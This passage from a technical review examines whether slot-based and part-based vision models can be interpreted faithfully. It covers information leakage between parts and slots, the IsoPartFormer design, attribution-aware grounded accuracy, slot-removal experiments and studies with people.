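| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| IsoPartFormer, smaller version | 92.2 | not applicable | 90.7 |
| IsoPartFormer, larger version | 92.6 | not applicable | 91.9 |

The drops in the second column overstate the dependence on leakage, because the models had not been trained on isolated parts. PDiscoFormer lost 33 points but regained 29 of them after retraining. ProtoPNet and ProtoViT recovered much less, so their small regions probably don't contain enough information on their own.

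A test can alter the image without changing how the network works. Tomczyk and colleagues covered a part with a plain colour, a blur or noise and measured how much evidence the model still credited to it. In models that explain decisions through parts or learned examples of parts, the covered part kept between 62% and 108% of its original evidence. A person could look at a highlighted beak while most of the evidence came from the rest of the bird.

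IsoPartFormer divides an object into six parts and encodes each without access to the others. Some evidence depends on how parts look together, so the model also encodes each of the 15 pairs and scores each pair separately. A class's final score is the sum of its part and pair scores. Evidence from the combination of head and wing therefore counts toward that pair's score and cannot affect the head's score.

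To check the isolation, the researchers replaced one part of an image with the same part from an image of another class. On the fine-grained datasets, such as birds and aircraft, the new part pointed to the class it came from in 57% to 80% of cases and to the original image's class in at most 0.5%. The scores of the other parts hardly changed.

Isolation lowered accuracy on birds, aircraft and cars by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points compared with the same model using ordinary attention. The loss can be larger when the background is informative. On some general collections of photographs, the best ordinary models were more accurate, and Tomczyk and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their model processing only the object.

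The extra computation is moderate because each isolated part is small. In the larger version, every patch passes once through the first 36 of the transformer's 40 blocks. It then passes through the last four up to six times, once with its own part and once with each of that part's five pairs. By this rough count, a patch goes through up to 60 blocks instead of 40, not counting the computation needed to find the parts.

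It is less clear how much this isolation helps people. In a pilot study with 33 participants, people predicted the model's decision 51.5% of the time with IsoPartFormer's explanations, 46.5% with ProtoViT's and 33.3% with PDiscoFormer's. The researchers report a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer. The isolation is also slightly incomplete, because the parts' outlines are drawn by a network that receives the whole image, so their shapes could still carry information from elsewhere in it.

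### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage in concept bottlenecks and similar models. There, a concept's representation leaks if it reveals more about another concept or the final answer than the concept's true value would.

Lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If a list has no entry for scales, a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. Letting other information through makes the model more accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this leakage benign if it supplies the information that the concepts lack, and if the information about each concept stays in a known place, so that a person can correct that concept without disturbing the rest.

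In one experiment, two models classified birds using 22 of the 112 available concepts, and one of them also had 500 unnamed numbers. The model with the extra numbers identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the other, and the two predicted the concepts almost equally well. On average, they shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species.

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models stop responding when a person corrects their concepts. Training them to give the right answer when all the concepts have their true values remedies this by teaching them to use the concepts where available. Without this step, the two models shared only about two of their top five inputs.

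The experiment shows that a model can leak and still respond properly to corrections. It is weaker evidence that people can understand such a model. The unnamed numbers raised accuracy by almost 26 points, so together they affect many predictions, even if few rank among the top five inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't explain what its concepts leave out either. The paper also sets aside the concern that leakage helps models learn misleading cues, arguing that this is a problem for neural networks in general.

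The argument from missing information is less persuasive for slots, because the model loses no information if only the ball's slot stores the ball's colour. Shadows, reflections and the overall setting are harder to assign to one object, but they could have a separate labelled vector, much as IsoPartFormer gives separate scores to pairs of parts. Ordinary slots don't meet the second condition for benign leakage, because information leaked from the ball can occupy the same numbers in the cube's slot as the cube's own colour.

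## Whether a model's answers depend on the slots a person would inspect

Even if a slot matches the red cube exactly and contains nothing about the ball, the model's answer "red" can come from another slot or from the wording of the question. SCOUTER avoids this problem because its class scores are sums of what each slot attends to. Most models pass their slots through many more layers, so finding out which slots an answer depends on requires an experiment.

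### Right answers from the wrong slots

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, connected eight slot models to language models and asked the combined systems questions about photographs. A small MLP turned each slot into a vector in the format the language model uses for words. They first trained only this MLP, then the MLP and the language model together. The language model received each photograph only as slots, usually seven.

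The questions came from GQA, a collection that marks the objects needed to answer each question. An existing score, grounded accuracy (G-Acc), gives each right answer credit according to how well the predicted mask overlaps those objects. It ignores which slots the answer depended on. The researchers therefore introduced attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA), which counts only the slots to which the answer is most sensitive. For $N$ questions, the two scores are

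$$\text{G-Acc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\mathrm{IoU}(A_i,G_i),\qquad \text{AwGA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\mathrm{IoU}(T_i,G_i).$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $G_i$ is the true mask of the objects that question $i$ is about, and $A_i$ is the mask predicted from the slots. IoU is the same measure of overlap as in mBO. $T_i$ combines the masks of the most influential slots, using as many slots as there are objects in $G_i$. The researchers rank the slots using each one's gradient, which measures how much the output changes when the slot changes slightly.

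For example, a model is shown a photograph of a cup on a table and asked what colour the cup is. The cup covers 100 pixels. The mask of the cup's slot covers 80 of them and 20 pixels outside the cup, so its overlap with the cup is 80/120, or 0.67. The mask of the table's slot covers the other 20 cup pixels and 380 pixels of table, so its overlap with the cup is 20/480, or 0.04. If the model correctly answers "white" and is most sensitive to the cup's slot, it scores 0.67 on both G-Acc and AwGA. If it is instead most sensitive to the table's slot, the same answer still scores 0.67 on G-Acc but only 0.04 on AwGA. A wrong answer scores zero on both.

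The table gives results with Phi-2, a language model with about three billion parameters. The last two columns show each score divided by the accuracy, which gives the average overlap among right answers. mFRESA is the paper's own model, which learns by reconstructing an image's pixels, edges and DINOv2 features. DINOSAURv2 is DINOSAUR with DINOv2 as its encoder.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | G-Acc (%) | AwGA (%) | Overlap per right answer, G-Acc | Overlap per right answer, AwGA |
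|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2 | 66.3 | 32.4 | 11.9 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 61.1 | 33.9 | 13.3 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| SPOT | 64.1 | 38.5 | 12.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| mFRESA | 67.6 | 39.2 | 13.9 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Every model's mFRESA score fell by more than half when only the most influential slots counted. With Qwen2-7B, a larger language model, it also fell by more than half, from 41.3% to 15.9%. In one published example, SPOT and another slot model both answer correctly, but the slots that most influenced their answers cover the wrong part of the picture.

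### What a low score can mean

AwGA can also be low when the model uses the right slots. If three slots divide the cup among them, the score counts only one of the three masks, because the question is about one object. The researchers intend this penalty for fragmentation. But if a question concerns two objects that share a slot, the score must include a second slot, which may cover something irrelevant. Both situations are common in photographs, and the score doesn't distinguish them from an answer based on the wrong object.

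The researchers don't report how randomly chosen slots score. For a question about one object and a model with seven slots, a random choice picks the best slot one time in seven. With mFRESA's masks, that gives an average overlap of about 0.08, plus any overlap from the other masks. Questions about several objects would have a higher chance level. The measured 0.21 is therefore probably better than chance, but perhaps not by much.

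Gradients also measure only local sensitivity. Suppose a model answers "red" whenever the cube's slot supplies more than 2 units of evidence, and the slot supplies 5. Changing the slot slightly doesn't change the answer, so the gradient is zero, but removing the slot would change it. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. With this method, AwGA was even lower, at 8.3% for FT-DINOSAUR and 9.5% for mFRESA. This corresponds to an overlap of about 0.14 among correct answers for both models.

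Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth consider AwGA robust to the choice of method because the two methods ranked six models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.77. That supports using AwGA to compare models. It gives less support for using AwGA to measure how often a model uses the right slot, since the two methods' scores differ by about a third.

The language model's layers repeatedly mix information from the slots and the words, so an answer may depend on a combination of slots that a ranking of single slots doesn't capture. The model may also not need the slots at all. With random noise in place of the image vectors, a Phi-2 system still answered 38.2% of GQA questions correctly, compared with 53.9% for mFRESA. If someone asks for the colour of a banana, "yellow" is a good guess even without the photograph. No slot then has much influence on the answer, and the ranking of slots means little.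 Inspection still fails in this case, because the banana's slot appears to explain an answer that didn't depend on it.

### Removing a slot

A more direct test is to remove a slot and see whether the answer changes. No published study seems to do this for a question-answering model built on standard slot attention. The closest test is in *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a paper from the company Baize Tongjing Technology about predicting events in videos. Its model also has a fixed set of slots, but they collect features through ordinary attention instead of competing for them. The researchers also trained the slots with object labels.

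On Physion++, a set of simulated physical scenes, the model answered a yes-or-no question about the outcome of each of 800 test cases. It was right 71.8% of the time with all its slots, 70.9% without an irrelevant object's slot, and 63.3% without the slot of the object in question. Its answers therefore depended more on the slot a person would inspect than on an irrelevant one.

However, a version that used only general visual features, with no slots, was right 66.1% of the time, so removing one important slot hurt accuracy more than having no slots. This is probably because the final layers were trained with that slot filled, and the gap disrupted them. With the slot removed, the model answered "yes" 565 times instead of 401. The 8.5-point drop therefore reflects both the lost information and the unfamiliar input. Replacing the slot with one from another scene, as in the editing experiments,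 would separate the two effects better.

The researchers ran a similar test on 3,557 questions about what would happen next in CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects. Removing the object the question asked about lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 43.5%, and removing an unrelated object lowered it to 47.3%. The second drop was more than 40% as large as the first. Some of it may be legitimate, since an object that the question doesn't mention can still cause a collision.

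Slots that look unimportant can also affect the answer. The logic network in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* normally discards redundant slots before it compares objects. A version that kept them scored 72.5% on one reasoning task, compared with 88.5% for the normal version. This comparison of two designs doesn't show which slots a particular answer used, but it is a reason to inspect the redundant slots too.

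### When only a few slots carry the information

Experiments on learning from video are more encouraging. In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) trained agents to imitate behaviour in videos, most of which had no record of the actions. Their method infers a "latent action", a vector that explains the change from one frame to a later one, and trains the agent to predict that vector. A moving background interferes with this method because changes in the background can look like the results of actions.

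The researchers therefore inferred latent actions from slots instead of whole frames. To choose the slots, they trained a linear probe to predict the true action from one slot at a time, using a few videos with recorded actions. One slot predicted the actions much better than the others when the model had up to eight slots, and two slots did when it had more. On a basketball task with a simulated robot arm, only agents trained using the top-ranked slots succeeded. Across eight tasks, this method recovered about half of the performance lost to moving backgrounds.

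Stronger image features don't seem to explain the gain. On the basketball task, giving the method DINOv2's summary vector of the whole frame did not improve on the original method. The contrast with AwGA, however, is partly due to design. Klepach and colleagues selected the slots before inferring the actions, so the other slots could not influence what the agent learned, whereas a language model that receives all seven slots can use any of them.

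The concentration also came partly from slots merging objects. On the robot tasks, one slot often held both the arm and the objects it was handling, even when there were more slots than objects. A person could find the slot that mattered and still not know whether the arm or the ball determined the action. Using more slots also made inspection harder by producing nearly identical copies. If two slots hold the same information, removing one may change nothing even though the model relies on that information.

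In the older experiments by Dittadi and colleagues, the readout received one slot at a time, so its prediction could depend only on that slot. They tested synthetic scenes in which one object had a new colour, a shape absent from training, or a texture based on the print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. Predictions about the other objects stayed almost as accurate as before.

Predictions about the unfamiliar object were often much worse, although the models usually still separated it well from the rest of the scene. Retraining the readout on the altered scenes hardly helped, which suggests that the slot itself did not represent the object properly. A clean mask around an unfamiliar object therefore does not show that the model represents the object correctly.

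### What the bottleneck costs

A person can look through seven slots much more easily than 196 patch vectors, but the slots give the language model less information. The table shows some of the results that Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth obtained with Phi-2. The systems in the first column received random noise instead of an image.

| Test | Noise (%) | DINOSAURv2, 7 slots (%) | mFRESA, 7 slots (%) | DINOv2, 196 vectors (%) |
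|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2: general questions about images | 44.7 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 71.2 |
| POPE: whether an object is present | 64.9 | 81.8 | 82.1 | 82.0 |
| SugarCrepe: choosing the correct caption | 49.4 | 76.0 | 77.3 | 82.1 |
| NaturalBench: hard pairs of images and questions | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 8.4 |

Using slots did not lower scores on questions about whether an object was present, but it lowered them by five to eight points on general questions and captions. On NaturalBench, which requires a model to recognise objects, match properties to them and understand how they relate, even the better of the two slot models scored only half as high as DINOv2. This is disappointing because slots are supposed to make it easier to match properties to objects.

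The slot models differ from DINOv2 both in how they group information and in how many vectors they pass on, so their lower accuracy may not come from dividing the image by objects. A comparison with seven vectors made another way, such as by averaging the patches in seven regular blocks, would separate the two effects. The language model did about as well with slots as with DINOv2 on some harder tests, such as asking how many objects there would be if someone added two.

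To recover accuracy lost by using slots, a designer may add inputs that bypass them, as some robot controllers do. The model's answers may then depend less on the slots a person would inspect.

### Better masks and better answers

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth argue that mask scores, which researchers usually use to choose slot models, are a poor guide to usefulness. Of the four models they compared on this point, FT-DINOSAUR had the best masks, with an instance mBO of 36.1 on COCO, but the lowest accuracy on VQAv2, at 61.0%. DINOSAURv2 had an mBO of 28.4 and an accuracy of 63.8%. The rank correlation between mask overlap and accuracy was −0.2.

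Four models are too few to support a general conclusion. The three other than FT-DINOSAUR rank in the same order on both measures. FT-DINOSAUR is also the only one whose encoder changed during training, and the researchers suggest that training it on a fairly small collection of photographs made its features less useful for other tasks. If so, the result is more a reason for caution about that kind of training than about mask scores. Across all eight models, mask overlap correlated positively but modestly with accuracy on the GQA questions, at 0.35 with Phi-2 and 0.50 with Qwen2-7B.

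Some studies found a much closer link. Dittadi and colleagues trained ten copies of each slot model on each of five synthetic datasets. Across these models, ARI correlated strongly with how accurately a readout could predict the objects' properties. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* used slots from different stages of one model's training and kept the planning system's design fixed. When the task was to push a T-shaped block into place, planning success correlated with FG-ARI at 0.96 and with mBO at 0.94.

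Those last figures probably overstate the link, because many things improve together as a model trains, including features that no mask score measures. The gains also levelled off once the masks were good, and did so early on a second task, moving a cube. This suggests that badly divided scenes harm later layers, but that among models with fairly good masks, the scores are a poor guide to which model will answer questions best, and an even poorer guide to which slot an answer used.

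### Studies with people

No published study seems to test whether slots help people predict a model's behaviour on new images, or find its errors, better than heatmaps or distributed features do. The survey on OCEAN comes closest, but its participants guessed the model's prediction after seeing the explanation for that prediction, which is easier than predicting its behaviour on new images.

Other studies tested whether people recognise the concepts a model has learned. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), 20 participants per concept looked at highlighted image regions and chose phrases to describe them. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) asked 72 people to spot the image that didn't belong to a concept, find another that did, and name the concept. A person could do these tasks well without knowing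 whether a prediction depended on the concept.

Heatmaps are a low standard for slots to beat. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that heatmaps helped people notice some of the features an image classifier was sensitive to, but gave them very little help in predicting its output for new images.

Dividing a heatmap into objects doesn't necessarily make it easy to use. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, trained an agent to play Ms. Pacman. They measured each object's effect on the agent's choice by painting over one object at a time and recording how the expected reward of the chosen move changed. Participants watched short clips of the game and judged whether a set of these object maps came from the clip they had just seen.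 They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate task, participants predicted the agent's next move from either object maps or ordinary screenshots. In one case, 75% of the screenshot group expected it to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group expected it to keep going down towards the pellets, so the maps seem to have changed what people expected. The study didn't test slots, because it found objects by matching the screen against stored pictures. However, its maps measured each object's effect on the decision, which slot masks don't.

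A study of slots could follow the design of *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), which recruited 1,150 participants and taught them about a classifier with explanations, without explanations, or with heatmaps unrelated to its decisions. The participants then predicted what the classifier would do. In one experiment, people who saw the unrelated heatmaps made worse predictions than people who saw no explanation. Slot masks could have the same effect if they direct people to a cup when the model's answer depends on a table, so a study of slots would need a group that sees no masks.
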